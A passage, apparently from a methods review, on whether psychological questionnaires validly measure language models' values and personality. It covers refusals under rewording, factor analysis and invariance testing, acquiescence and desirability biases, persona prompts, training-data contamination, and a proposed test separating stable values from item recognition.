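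Bellibatlu and colleagues had this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they showed 25 models the same items under two differently worded instructions and measured how often the two verdicts matched. They warn that rewording can itself affect whether a model refuses, so analysing only the answered pairs selects them by something the rewording may have changed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the medical passages, they could only establish that between 0.486 and 0.746 of the verdicts matched. The range is 0.26 wide because 130 of the 500 pairs were unresolved, and each could have been a match or a mismatch. They preferred to publish this range because a single figure would have depended on an assumption nobody could check.

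They also repeated the comparison of the three Claude models using only the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered under both wordings. The estimates changed by no more than 0.008. This shows that the differences between the models did not come from their answering different sets of items. The selection problem remains, because the shared set excludes every item that any of the models refused under either wording.

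Their simplest suggestion for detecting the problem is to count the pairs in which a model refuses under one wording and answers under the other. If there are none, rewording hasn't visibly affected which items the model answers, and comparing the available ratings is reasonable. If there are many, the researcher should report the change in refusals as a finding and give bounds for the change in ratings. The same applies when comparing the plain prompt with the test-taker role, whose purpose is to change how often the model answers.

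## Testing whether the items form the same scales as in people

Even when model X answers every item, a researcher who averages its six care ratings assumes that they all reflect the same thing. Psychologists have some evidence for this in people, mostly because many people's answers to these items vary together. A model's ratings may vary together for other reasons, or not at all. Researchers can test the assumption with factor analysis. To compare model X with people, they also need a stricter test, for measurement invariance.

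### What factor analysis estimates

Factor analysis treats each answer as a sum:

answer = intercept + loading × construct + error.

For a care item, the construct is the respondent's unobserved concern for care, usually scaled so that the average person is at 0. The intercept is the expected answer from a respondent at 0, and the loading is how much the expected answer rises when concern rises by one unit. The error is everything else that affects the answer, such as an ambiguous word. If an item has an intercept of 3.5 and a loading of 0.8, a person one unit above average should answer about 4.3.

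Researchers cannot observe the construct, so they estimate the loadings from the correlations between items. If they rescale every item to a variance of 1, and a single construct explains everything the items share, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings. Items with loadings of 0.7 and 0.5, for example, should have a correlation of 0.35. Six items have 15 correlations but only six loadings to fit them, so the data can contradict the single-construct model.

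In exploratory factor analysis, software looks for groups of items that vary together, and the researcher judges whether the groups make sense. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies the groups beforehand and measures how well they fit the data. Two common measures of fit are the CFI and the RMSEA. A perfect fit has a CFI of 1 and an RMSEA of 0. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) require a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06 in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, an experimental study that preceded their position paper.

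### The steps of an invariance test

To test invariance, a researcher fits the same factor model to two groups. The researcher then requires more of the model's parameters to be equal in both groups, step by step, and checks each time whether the fit becomes clearly worse.

| What must be equal | Usual name | Comparison it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The grouping of items into factors | Configural invariance | Whether the questionnaire has the same scales in both groups |
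| The loadings as well | Metric invariance | How the construct relates to other things, such as whether concern for care is as closely tied to warning people of danger in models as in people |
| The intercepts as well | Scalar invariance | Average scores |

Some researchers go on to require equal error variances, but comparing averages doesn't depend on that.

If the loadings differ, the same difference in scores means different things in the two groups. With a loading of 0.8 in people and 0.4 in models, one more unit of concern adds 0.8 to a person's answer and only 0.4 to a model's.

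Equal loadings are still not enough for comparing averages, because

difference in average answers = difference in intercepts + loading × difference in the construct.

Suppose models and people have the same average concern for care, and an item has a loading of 0.8 in both groups but an intercept of 3.5 for people and 4.1 for models. The models' average answer will be 0.6 higher. A researcher who assumed equal intercepts would wrongly conclude that the models have 0.75 units more concern for care (0.6 / 0.8).

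Comparisons between language models need this test too, because developers train the models on different data and adapt them to different degrees, as Sühr and colleagues point out in their later position paper.

### Agreement and reversed items

A tendency to agree with everything raises the intercepts of all the items. To detect it, a researcher needs a questionnaire with reversed items, which express the opposite of what the scale measures.

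Suppose a model rates the statement "It upsets me when people suffer" 4 out of 5, and also gives a 4 to "Other people's suffering doesn't bother me". The researcher reverses the second answer (6 − 4 = 2), and the average is a neutral 3. If the scale had contained only statements of the first kind, the model would have scored 4. Another model, which rates the first statement 4 and the second 2, scores 4 with or without the reversed statement. The MFQ has no reversed items, so it can't distinguish between models like these.

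Even with reversed items, a model could score 3 by rating both statements 3, so the researcher should report separate averages for regular and reversed items.

In 2023, Sühr and colleagues measured this tendency on a 50-item personality test that 1,015,342 people had also answered. They reversed the answers to the reversed items, then subtracted the average score on those items from the average on the ordinary ones. The result for the first model above would be 4 − 2 = 2. The average for people was close to zero, compared with 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, an open model from Meta. GPT-4's value was higher than that of 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

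If the tendency to agree shifts every rating equally, it raises the score on a scale with no reversed items by half of this difference, or 0.3 points for GPT-4 and 0.75 for the other two. A shift of that size could change a model's apparent politics. With a shift of 0.75, a model that would otherwise average 2.0 on the MFQ's loyalty and authority items would score 2.75 on both, about the same as politically moderate Americans (2.67 and 2.75). Liberals differ from conservatives mainly by scoring lower on loyalty, authority and purity, so a tendency to agree makes a model look more conservative. This may be one reason Abdulhai and colleagues found GPT-3's default profile closest to that of conservatives, although they did not test for it.

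### Repeated runs as respondents

Factor analysis needs many respondents who differ on the construct being measured. The MFQ's 30 items have 435 pairwise correlations, and each is imprecise in a small sample. With 56 respondents, an observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.52. Researchers who study language models have to use repeated runs, personas or different models as respondents, and the variation between respondents has a different source in each case.

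*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared three GPT models with 365 British people on two questionnaires. One was the 60-item HEXACO, which measures six personality traits, and the other used 42 items to measure dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. Each model answered the questionnaires 401 times, at temperatures drawn at random between 0 and 1.

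The most recent model, GPT-4 Turbo, never varied its answers to some of the items, so the researchers could not analyse its data. For each of the other two models, answers to the dark-trait items shared too little variance for a factor analysis. On the HEXACO, the expected six-factor model had a mediocre fit in people (CFI 0.75). For GPT-3.5 it produced impossible correlations between factors (greater than 1), and for GPT-4 the software found no solution.

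In the exploratory analysis, most items grouped by trait in people, but in both GPT models the largest factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items from different traits. In the models, scoring direction therefore affected the grouping more than the subject of the item did. The problem may have arisen because the models were reacting more to the response scale than to the statements.

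Peereboom and colleagues also worked out what they would have reported from average scores alone, including that GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty. But in runs where GPT-3.5 scored higher on cruelty, it also tended to score higher on honesty and humility (a correlation of 0.40), while in people the correlation was −0.33. For GPT-4 the correlation was negative, as in people (−0.22), so a researcher who looked only at the scale scores might have concluded that the questionnaires worked for GPT-4, even though the items did not form the expected factors.

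The study is good evidence against treating runs of a model as people, but weaker evidence that the models lack stable traits, because runs of one model differ mainly by chance.

### How alpha can be high when the factor model fails

Giving models personas makes their answers vary more. In their second experiment, Sühr and colleagues gave the same three models a 60-item personality test and asked them to answer as each of 100 people, described in a few short statements about things like diet, work and hobbies. People's answers to this test form five clear groups, one per trait, but none of the models' answers did. GPT-4's answers partly separated ordinary items from reversed ones, and the other two models' answers hardly did.

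The table shows results averaged over the five traits, for runs in which the language models could see their earlier answers. Alpha is Cronbach's alpha, which researchers normally want to be at least .70. The CFI columns show how well the answers fit a statistical model with one factor per trait and one that divides each trait into the three narrower parts the test's designers intended.

| Respondents | Alpha | CFI, one factor | CFI, three parts |
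|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Llama 2's answers have the highest alpha, but a one-factor model fits them worst. Judged by alpha alone, they would seem more reliable than people's.

This is possible because alpha depends only on the number of items and their average correlation. For *k* items with equal variances and an average correlation *r*,

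α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Suppose three care items concern animals and three concern elderly people. Items correlate at 0.8 within each group and not at all between groups. Six of the 15 pairs then have a correlation of 0.8 and nine have 0, so the average is 0.32 and alpha is 0.74. The scale passes the usual test although it measures two unrelated things. A single factor can't produce this pattern, so a confirmatory factor analysis would reject a one-factor model. Researchers should therefore check the factor model before they interpret alpha.

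The contrast between language models and people is easy to overstate. In the table, GPT-4 fits about as well as people with one factor per trait, and neither reaches 0.95. People's answers come close to an acceptable fit only in the model with three parts, and reach or nearly reach it once the researchers also allow for a tendency to agree. The software could not fit that last version to the language models' answers. The human figures come from earlier studies, so small differences between rows mean little. Sühr and colleagues also recorded invalid answers from the GPT models as a neutral 3, which would weaken the factors if it happened often. Because no language model passed the first step, they could not compare loadings or intercepts with those of people.

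### The favourable case

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, reached a more positive conclusion. They gave 18 models two personality tests, one with 300 items and one with 44, along with 11 tests of related characteristics. They used 1,250 prompt variations, which combined 50 short biographies with different instructions and answer formats. The models rated each item separately, so no answer could influence the next.

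They checked whether the two personality tests agreed rather than relying on factor analysis, which they treated as exploratory. Extraversion on one test should correlate strongly with extraversion on the other, and this correlation should be at least 0.40 higher, on average, than the correlations with other traits. Each trait should also relate to the 11 further tests at least as strongly as it does in people. Some models met these requirements under some prompts, and the larger models and those trained to follow instructions did best.

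As with all personas, the variation in scores came from the descriptions. One biography described someone who blogs about aquariums, is allergic to peanuts and hopes to own a ferret. If a model infers on both tests that this person is shy, its two extraversion scores will agree. Across 50 biographies, that produces a strong correlation. The researchers reused each biography across the tests so that they could link the scores, but the correlation would be just as strong if the model had no level of extraversion of its own. Serapio-García and colleagues call the traits "synthetic" and limit their claim to particular models and prompts, so their results don't contradict this reading. Their evidence doesn't prove that personality tests work on models in general.

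A similar problem affects *MindShift* (2025), which calls the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire, a valid tool for models. When prompts told large models to lean strongly towards a trait, the score moved in the expected direction 98% to 100% of the time. Alpha was also high for models that passed the questionnaire's check for inconsistent answers. The shifts show that the models responded to what the items were about and followed instructions, but neither the shifts nor, for the reasons above, the high alpha shows that the items form the same scales as in people.

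### Different models as respondents

The remaining option is to treat each model as one respondent, which is closest to how people use the scores to compare models. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) did this with 56 models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. It compared the models with 20,993 people on a 300-item personality test in which 40% to 60% of each trait's items are reversed.

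They assume that each answer contains a trait, a response bias and some noise. The bias is a preference for one end of the scale whatever the item is about. Let *F* be a respondent's average answer to the ordinary items, *R* the average answer to the reversed items before any reversal, and *m* the midpoint. Then

trait = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2

bias = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*.

The model that gave a 4 to both statements about suffering has a trait of 3 and a bias of 1. The model that answered 4 and 2 has a trait of 4 and no bias.

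If respondents differ mainly in the trait, *F* and *R* should be negatively correlated. Across the five traits, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. From these correlations, Meyer and colleagues calculated that response bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of those between people. Excluding the five models that gave the same answer to every item did not make any of the models' correlations negative.

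Some models were biased toward high ratings and others toward low ones, so acquiescence explains only part of the bias, and researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every model's score. The bias was only slightly weaker in larger open models, and none of the correlations with size was significant. The ten commercial models were less biased than the open ones. Their bias was about the same as the typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but roughly twice as large on openness and extraversion.

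Meyer and colleagues then looked at 29 scales and tasks, adding measures of willingness to take risks. The larger the share of reversed items in a scale, the lower the average correlation between its items (r = −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people). The models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96 on scales with few or no reversed items, but near zero or negative on balanced scales, and on one task alpha was −0.52. In the open models, the only ones tested this way, the pattern persisted when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, showed the models their earlier answers or read the probabilities of the answers instead of the text.

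The method explains only differences between models. If developers had trained all 56 models to be equally agreeable, the shared agreeableness would not count as variation, and bias would still account for most of the variation that remained. However, most of the models' trait estimates were close to the midpoint, so there is little sign of strong shared traits. The study also covered only personality and risk, and Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to other areas, which would include values.

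### The structure of values

Schwartz's theory makes a more detailed prediction about structure than moral foundations theory. It arranges values in a circle, where neighbours such as self-direction and stimulation are compatible and opposites such as self-direction and conformity conflict. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' answers have this structure. They gave the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire to six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, 300 times for each of five prompts. This version of the questionnaire divides the original ten values into 19, with three items each.

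They used multidimensional scaling, which places the values on a flat map so that values with similar answers are close together. They then rotated each model's map to match one based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups and added up the squared distances between corresponding values. A result of 0 would mean the maps were identical.

With the plain questionnaire, the distances ranged from 0.42 to 0.92. When the model was given a name to answer as, such as a title and surname, they ranged from 0.12 to 0.71. With the best prompt, the model was to answer as a person who holds one particular value, such as someone who obeys all rules and laws. The distances then ranged from 0.10 to 0.23, and Gemini Pro's fell from 0.87 to 0.11 at temperature 0.

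Each prompt named only one of the 19 values and left the model to work out the rest, so the result isn't simply circular. In most of the models, ratings were highest for the named value, slightly lower for its neighbours and lowest for values on the opposite side of the circle. The models had therefore learned how values fit together in people. This is a substantial finding, but it concerns their knowledge of people, and Rozen and colleagues conclude that models can't be treated as individuals with a coherent set of priorities. With the plain prompt, the answers either hardly varied or were inconsistent between items about the same value.

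The models' average ratings resembled people's more closely than the correlations between ratings did. For many combinations of model and prompt, the order of the 19 values correlated above 0.8 with the human order, with benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. This doesn't show that the scales work the same way in models as in people. Rozen and colleagues compared maps and rankings but did not test loadings or intercepts, so their results can't show that a model values benevolence more than people do.

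As is standard for Schwartz's questionnaire, they took the useful precaution of subtracting the respondent's average rating across all items from the score for each value. If a model rates everything half a point too high, the adjusted scores stay the same. A researcher can do this with the MFQ too, but the adjusted scores show only relative priorities. A model that rates care 5 and everything else 4 gets the same result as one that rates care 2 and everything else 1.

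### Testing the MFQ on models

The MFQ has no reversed items, so a high alpha across models would be hard to interpret. Meyer and colleagues found the highest alphas on scales without reversed items, where the agreement between items came mostly from bias.

The simplest improvement is to write an opposite for each agreement item, present it in a separate conversation, and calculate the trait and bias from the formulas above. However, reversed items make people's answers somewhat less consistent. The relevance items are harder to reverse, because the opposite of "this is relevant to right and wrong" is only that it isn't relevant.

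Meyer and colleagues suggest keeping the items and reversing the answer scale for half of them, which is easier, but nobody has tested it yet. It might cancel a preference for high numbers or for the last option, but not acquiescence.

The MFQ's five-factor model often fits people's answers poorly, so a comparison between people and language models may fail at the first step for reasons unrelated to the models. It is more practical to start with one foundation, give the same items (including the new opposites) to people and to as many separately developed models as possible, and test whether a single factor fits both groups. Testing the loadings and intercepts is worthwhile only if it does.

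If the test fails, or there are too few models to run it, the researcher can still compare answers to individual items. For example, a report can say that model X rated a statement 4.6 and the average American in the sample rated it 3.9. This comparison is valid whatever the factors look like, as long as both saw the same wording and response scale, but it doesn't show how much they care relative to each other.

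## Finding out why a model's answers agree with one another

Suppose model X rates all six care items 4 or 5 and all six authority items 2 or 3, in every wording and option order. A preference for high or low numbers can't explain that difference. The model may answer consistently because it has stable values, as researchers have often inferred from such results. It may also do so because it recognises what each item measures, gives the answer most people approve of, or saw the questionnaire and its scoring key in training.

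### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Stable value | Answers about a value agree however the researcher words the items, and the model's ordinary replies favour the same value. | Compare the original items with disguised items, new items and ordinary replies. |
| Recognition | Answers agree less when the wording hides what the item measures. | Rewrite the items to make their target less obvious. |
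| Social approval | Approved values score high, and the advantage shrinks when the model has to choose between equally admirable statements. | Pair such statements, or ask the model to make a good impression and see how far its scores move. |
| Exposure in training | Answers agree more on published items than on new items that are just as obvious. | Write new items with equally obvious wording. |

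Recognition depends on item transparency, or how easily a respondent can tell what an item measures from its wording. A personality item about having "a forgiving nature", for example, is easy to recognize as a measure of agreeableness.

The explanations can all be partly true of the same model. A model that recognises an item as about care can then give the approved answer. Recognition is also compatible with a stable value, since a person who cares about honesty will recognise an item about honesty too. So evidence of recognition makes the agreement between a model's answers weak evidence that it has values, but doesn't show that it has none.

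### Building a profile from ordinary replies

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested these explanations on eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. Each model answered the 40-item and 21-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire and the 44-item and 10-item versions of the Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire. The researchers presented the answer options in both orders and averaged the ratings.

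They then built a second profile of each model from the probability it gave to replies with known links to values. The replies come from *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which used 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, Reddit or the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each question, 520 in all.

Deciding which value each reply expresses was difficult. When Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write replies expressing a particular value, only 11.25% matched the intended one. So they asked 681 people how similar the replies were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each reply. The same people filled in the short value and personality questionnaires. Song and colleagues tagged a reply with benevolence, for example, if people's benevolence scores had a correlation of at least 0.30 with their similarity ratings for that reply. This gave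 286 value tags and 228 personality tags.

These tags are based on people's actual preferences, which is better than a coder's guess, but many may be wrong. With 46 raters, a correlation of 0.30 or more occurs by chance about 2% of the time. There are 5,200 combinations of reply and value, so chance alone could produce roughly 110 tags.

To score a value, the researchers calculated

score = average over questions of (average of log *P*(reply | question) over the replies tagged with that value).

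The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. All these scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means that the model gives the replies a higher probability. Only the order of values within a model is meaningful. For the larger Qwen 2.5 model, benevolence scored −161.8 and hedonism −204.9, so benevolence ranked higher.

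Longer replies score lower when token scores are added up. If each token contributed −2.5 on average, an extra 17 tokens would account for the whole difference between benevolence and hedonism. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using the average score per token.

### How far the profiles agree

The table shows the average rank correlation between profiles.

| Profiles compared | Total probability | Average per token |
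|---|---|---|
| 40-item and 21-item value questionnaires | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Replies and 40-item value questionnaire | 0.31 | −0.04 |
| Replies and 21-item value questionnaire | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| 44-item and 10-item personality questionnaires | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Replies and 44-item personality questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Replies and 10-item personality questionnaire | 0.11 | 0.14 |

In the main analysis, the two value questionnaires agreed better with each other than with the replies in all eight models, which would happen by chance once in 256 times. The size of the gap is less certain, since the correlation of 0.31 disappears under the other scoring rule. The correlation between the replies and the 40-item questionnaire also differed a lot between models. It was 0.72 for the larger Qwen 2.5 model and −0.08 for the smaller Qwen 3 model. The correlation of 0.74 between the two questionnaires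 is not a very demanding standard, because the 21-item questionnaire is a short version of the 40-item one.

Song and colleagues next asked whether items about the same value received similar scores. Cronbach's alpha needs many respondents, so they used a measure that works for a single model:

η² = variance between the averages of the values / total variance of the item scores,

with each value weighted by its number of items. Suppose a model rates three care items 5, 5 and 4 and three power items 2, 1 and 1. Knowing which value an item belongs to then explains 93% of the variation, so η² is 0.93. Even random labels explain something. With 40 items and ten values, chance gives 9/39, or 0.23.

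η² averaged 0.53 on the 40-item value questionnaire, well above chance, but only about 0.04 on the tagged replies, which is what random labels would give. The personality results were similar, with 0.49 on the questionnaire (chance 0.09) and about 0.02 on the replies (chance 0.03). A model that seemed consistently benevolent on the questionnaire did not consistently favour the replies that benevolent people prefer.

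### The check on people

This result would mean little if the tagged replies had no relation to questionnaire scores in people either. The researchers checked this with records from 559 of the original raters, using some people's records to tag the replies and the rest to test the tags. People in the test group gave higher ratings to replies that matched their own questionnaire profiles. The effect was statistically clear but tiny, with partial correlations of 0.06 for values and 0.03 for personality. Single ratings are noisy, so the correlation would probably be higher for averages over many replies, but most people had rated only eight questions.

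The researchers also calculated η² from people's average ratings of the replies. For values it was 0.084, compared with 0.023 for random labels and 0.022 for the models' probabilities, so the replies contain some value structure that the models' probabilities don't show. Even people's ratings were far below 0.53, so the drop from 0.53 to 0.04 greatly exaggerates the contrast between questionnaires and replies. For personality, people's ratings showed no significant structure either, so the models' failure to show any is uninformative.

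### Disguising the items

A more direct test of recognition is to hide what the items measure. The researchers first confirmed that models usually recognise what the original items measure. They showed seven of the models an item and the definition of a property, and asked whether the item measured that property. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 when a model finds every correct match and makes no false ones. F1 averaged between 0.69 and 0.83 on the four questionnaires and 0.09 on the tagged replies. The tagged replies scored low partly because the tags depend on who likes a reply, and a reader may not be able to tell that from the text.

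They then rewrote all 84 items from the two longer questionnaires as descriptions of concrete behaviour. "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". An item about following rules when nobody is watching became a description of someone waiting at a red light at an empty crossing at 3 a.m.

| | Value questionnaire: original / disguised | Personality questionnaire: original / disguised |
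|---|---|---|
| Recognition by the models (F1) | 0.70 / 0.63 | 0.85 / 0.68 |
| Consistency (η²) | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.49 / 0.24 |
| Models whose consistency fell | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Rank correlation with the replies | 0.31 / 0.42 | 0.26 / 0.46 |

For personality, this is good evidence that obvious wording contributes to consistency. For values, the evidence is only suggestive (p = .078), but the disguise was weak, because the models still recognised most of the targets. The order of the values changed little. The original and disguised versions correlated at 0.72, which is about as high as the agreement between the two original value questionnaires. Obvious wording may therefore affect how consistent a model's answers are more than which values rank highest.

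Another possible reason for the fall in consistency is that concrete items involve things other than the value they are meant to measure. One disguised item about security describes a kitchen where every jar has a label. A person who values security may still keep a messy kitchen, and the item doesn't literally apply to a model, which has no kitchen. Giving the disguised items to people would show how much of the loss of consistency comes from rewriting the items.

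The researchers also compared four models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and behave as an assistant. Average η² rose from 0.42 to 0.61 on the original value items but hardly changed on the disguised ones (0.453 to 0.447). All four models showed this pattern, though four are too few for a significant result, and the pattern did not appear on the personality questionnaire. Tuning therefore seems to strengthen a model's response to items that make it obvious what they measure. But the untuned models were already more consistent than chance, so training as an assistant can't fully explain the consistency.

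### Personas that change the ratings but not the replies

If a persona prompt makes a model answer a questionnaire like a particular group of people, a researcher might expect its answers to shift in the direction in which that group differs from the wider population. Song and colleagues gave seven models personas such as male, over 80, left-wing or educated below university level. They used cosine similarity to compare the resulting change in each value with the difference between that group and the whole sample in the European Social Survey, which had 37,398 usable respondents. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of changes have the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

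Across eight personas, the average similarity to people was 0.60 for the 40-item questionnaire, 0.47 for the 21-item one and −0.03 for the replies. The questionnaire's similarity was highest for the age personas (0.95 for young adults and 0.89 for people over 80) and low for women (0.06) and graduates (0.10). The questionnaire also exaggerated the differences. Relative to the spread of values in each profile, the personas shifted its scores more than three times as far as the real groups differ from the population.

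In the replies, the male persona had a similarity of −0.59 to real men, and the female persona had a similarity of 0.62 to real women. Men and women differ from the average in opposite directions, so both personas moved the profile in much the same direction. The left-wing and right-wing personas did the same. The change in probabilities seems to have depended little on which persona was mentioned.

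This is a useful warning for anyone who uses persona prompts to stand in for real groups. It is less clear that the models can't act out these groups' values, because GPT-4o wrote all the replies in its own style. A model told to speak as an 80-year-old may assign a low probability to all five replies because of their style, and the different values they express may then have little effect on the score.

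### Whether fixed replies count as behaviour

A model could rank five fixed replies in one order and still write something different to its users. The researchers respond that labelling the values in free text is very error-prone, while fixed replies let them use tags tested on people. They describe their measure as between a questionnaire and free writing.

They also checked whether the fixed replies were plausible. For each question, they had the model write ten replies of its own and ranked these with the five fixed ones by probability. The best fixed reply had a median rank of 4 out of 15. For both Gemma models the median was 11, so on at least half the questions, all ten of the model's own replies nearly always ranked above every fixed one. The Gemma profiles therefore describe preferences among replies those models would rarely give. A rank of 1, which was typical for the GPT-OSS models,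 isn't necessarily better evidence, because a short fixed reply can rank above a long one even when the model is much more likely to start writing the long one.

A bigger weakness is that the scoring compares replies to different questions. The self-direction score uses nine questions and the power score uses 45, and replies on some subjects are harder to predict than on others. Averaging per token corrects for length but not for subject. A better score would measure how much more probable a tagged reply is than the other replies to the same question, adjusted for length. Until someone finds the same gap with such a score, or in free replies, the study is strong evidence that questionnaire profiles don't carry over to this measure, but weaker evidence that they don't carry over to conduct in general.

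### Socially approved answers

People often describe themselves as better than they are, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. The best-known early study of it in models is *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys* (2024), by Salecha, Ireland and colleagues. According to *The Personality Trap* (2026), it found that models from several families gave more desirable answers once they could infer that they were being tested. Developers have since replaced those models, so the study is now useful mainly for its method of varying how obvious the test is and checking whether the scores change.

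Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, ran a later test on nine models. They gave each model 50 personas with known personality scores and asked it to answer a questionnaire twice for each persona, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. For each trait, they calculated

effect = average change in score / standard deviation of the changes,

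with the sign set so that a positive effect always means a more desirable answer.

The models rated 60 statements one at a time and also chose which statement in each of 30 pairs described them better. The two statements in a pair measured different traits but were almost equally desirable, differing by at most 0.18 on a nine-point scale, so neither choice would make a model look much better than the other. The shift towards desirable answers was consistently large with single ratings and much smaller with pairs, and the paired answers still largely recovered the personas' intended scores.

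The effect size measures how easily a questionnaire can be faked on request, not how much a model skews its answers toward desirable ones without being asked. If a model already gave the most desirable answers when told to answer honestly, its scores could not rise and the effect would be zero. For studying moral profiles, pairs of statements that people find equally admirable are probably more useful than the effect size. A researcher could ask a model to choose between a care statement and an authority statement matched in this way.

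In Song and colleagues' study, instruction tuning raised questionnaire scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points on the answer scale. The corresponding scores based on replies rose in seven comparisons and fell in five. The tuned models may therefore endorse kindness more readily than they favour kind replies. A high benevolence score alone isn't a sign of this bias, because people also tend to rank benevolence near the top.

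### Questionnaires in the training data

Researchers had suspected since the first studies that models had seen the questionnaires in training. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tried to measure this in 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used the MFQ, the longer value and personality questionnaires from Song's study, and the Short Dark Triad, which measures manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy.

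They tested whether models remember the items, know how the items are scored and can produce a requested score. The first two tests had two tasks each. The second figure in each cell of the table is for comparison. For recitation, it is the similarity between the item and a plain definition of what the item measures. For missing keywords, it is the 10th percentile of the 21 models' scores. In the last three rows, it is the result of guessing.

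| Task | Values | Personality | MFQ | Dark Triad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recite an item from its number (similarity) | 0.37 / 0.41 | 0.36 / 0.32 | 0.17 / 0.30 | 0.24 / 0.19 |
| Fill in a missing keyword (share correct) | 0.57 / 0.41 | 0.34 / 0.16 | 0.35 / 0.25 | 0.31 / 0.18 |
| Name what an item measures (F1) | 0.91 / 0.10 | 0.96 / 0.20 | 0.95 / 0.20 | 0.93 / 0.33 |
| Give the score for each option (average error) | 0.28 / 1.94 | 0.41 / 1.60 | 0.70 / 1.94 | 0.37 / 1.60 |
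| Choose the option that gives a requested score (average error) | 0.35 / 2.17 | 0.37 / 1.73 | 0.68 / 2.17 | 0.41 / 1.73 |

The evidence that models remember the questionnaires verbatim is weaker than Han and colleagues' conclusion suggests. They conclude that contamination is widespread and strongest for the value and personality questionnaires, but averaged over all four questionnaires, the recited items were no closer to the originals (0.31) than plain definitions were (0.32). Some models clearly remembered more. GPT-5 reached 0.56 and filled in 79% of the keywords, compared with an average of 39%.

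The last three tasks don't require any memory of the questionnaire. Anyone who understands English can see that an item about forgiveness concerns agreeableness, and that strong agreement should raise the score. High performance on these tasks shows that it is easy to see what the items measure and that the models can identify it. This matters for interpreting consistent answers, but it isn't evidence that the models have seen the questionnaire before. A model's ability to produce a requested score also doesn't show that it adjusts its answers toward a particular score when nobody has requested one.

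For the MFQ, memorised wording looks like a smaller problem than the transparency of the items. The models reproduced the items poorly but almost always identified which foundation an item belonged to.

### A procedure for comparing consistency

A researcher who wants to know why model X's MFQ answers agree can give it four sets of 30 items, with six items per foundation in each set:

1. The original items.
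2. Paraphrases that keep the subject and the obvious moral words but change the rest of the sentence.
3. Disguised items that describe concrete behaviour relevant to the same foundation without naming it.
4. New items about situations that the published questionnaires don't cover, worded as obviously as the originals.

All four sets need the same answer scale, separate conversations for each item and both option orders. Before looking at the ratings, the researcher should ask model X in other conversations which foundation each item measures. If it recognises the disguised items as easily as the originals, the comparison can't test recognition. Asking the model to fill in a missing keyword in the original and new items helps to detect exposure. Model X can't have memorised unpublished items, so its success on them shows how often it can guess a word from context.

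The researcher then calculates η² for each set. With 30 items and five foundations, the η² expected by chance is 4/29, or about 0.14. The researcher should also give all four sets to a sample of people and calculate η² for each person, because anyone's answers to disguised items may agree less with one another.

Suppose η² for model X is 0.55 on the original items, 0.53 on the paraphrases, 0.52 on the new items and 0.25 on the disguised ones, while people's average η² falls only slightly on the disguised items. Recognition is then the best explanation for much of the model's consistency. If η² instead falls on the new items, although they are just as obvious as the originals and people answer them consistently, exposure is more likely. If it falls on the paraphrases too, model X is reacting to the exact published wording.

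If consistency stays high in all four sets, social approval could still explain it. To test this, the researcher can ask people how admirable it would be to agree with each item. If these ratings predict model X's answers and the foundations don't improve the prediction, the model is probably giving socially approved answers. If the foundations do improve it, the case for a stable priority is stronger, and paired statements can test that case further.

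Small differences between sets are not conclusive. In Song and colleagues' study, shuffling the labels of the 40 value items typically moved η² by about 0.09, and a set of 30 items will be at least as noisy. It is therefore safer to run the comparison on several models and look for a change that most of them share.

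## Testing scores against what the model does

Suppose model X's care ratings stay high and its authority ratings stay low on new and disguised items, and social approval doesn't explain the difference. The researcher then has good reason to think that model X answers questions about care and authority consistently. But people mostly use language models for advice, text and decisions, and rarely for ratings. To learn whether the ratings predict what model X does in ordinary use, the researcher has to compare them with a criterion, an independent measure of its behaviour. Scores that agree with behaviour in realistic use have high ecological validity.

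### Choosing a criterion

The criterion should involve the same construct as the questionnaire and resemble real use. Researchers should be able to score it reliably and should choose it before they see any results.

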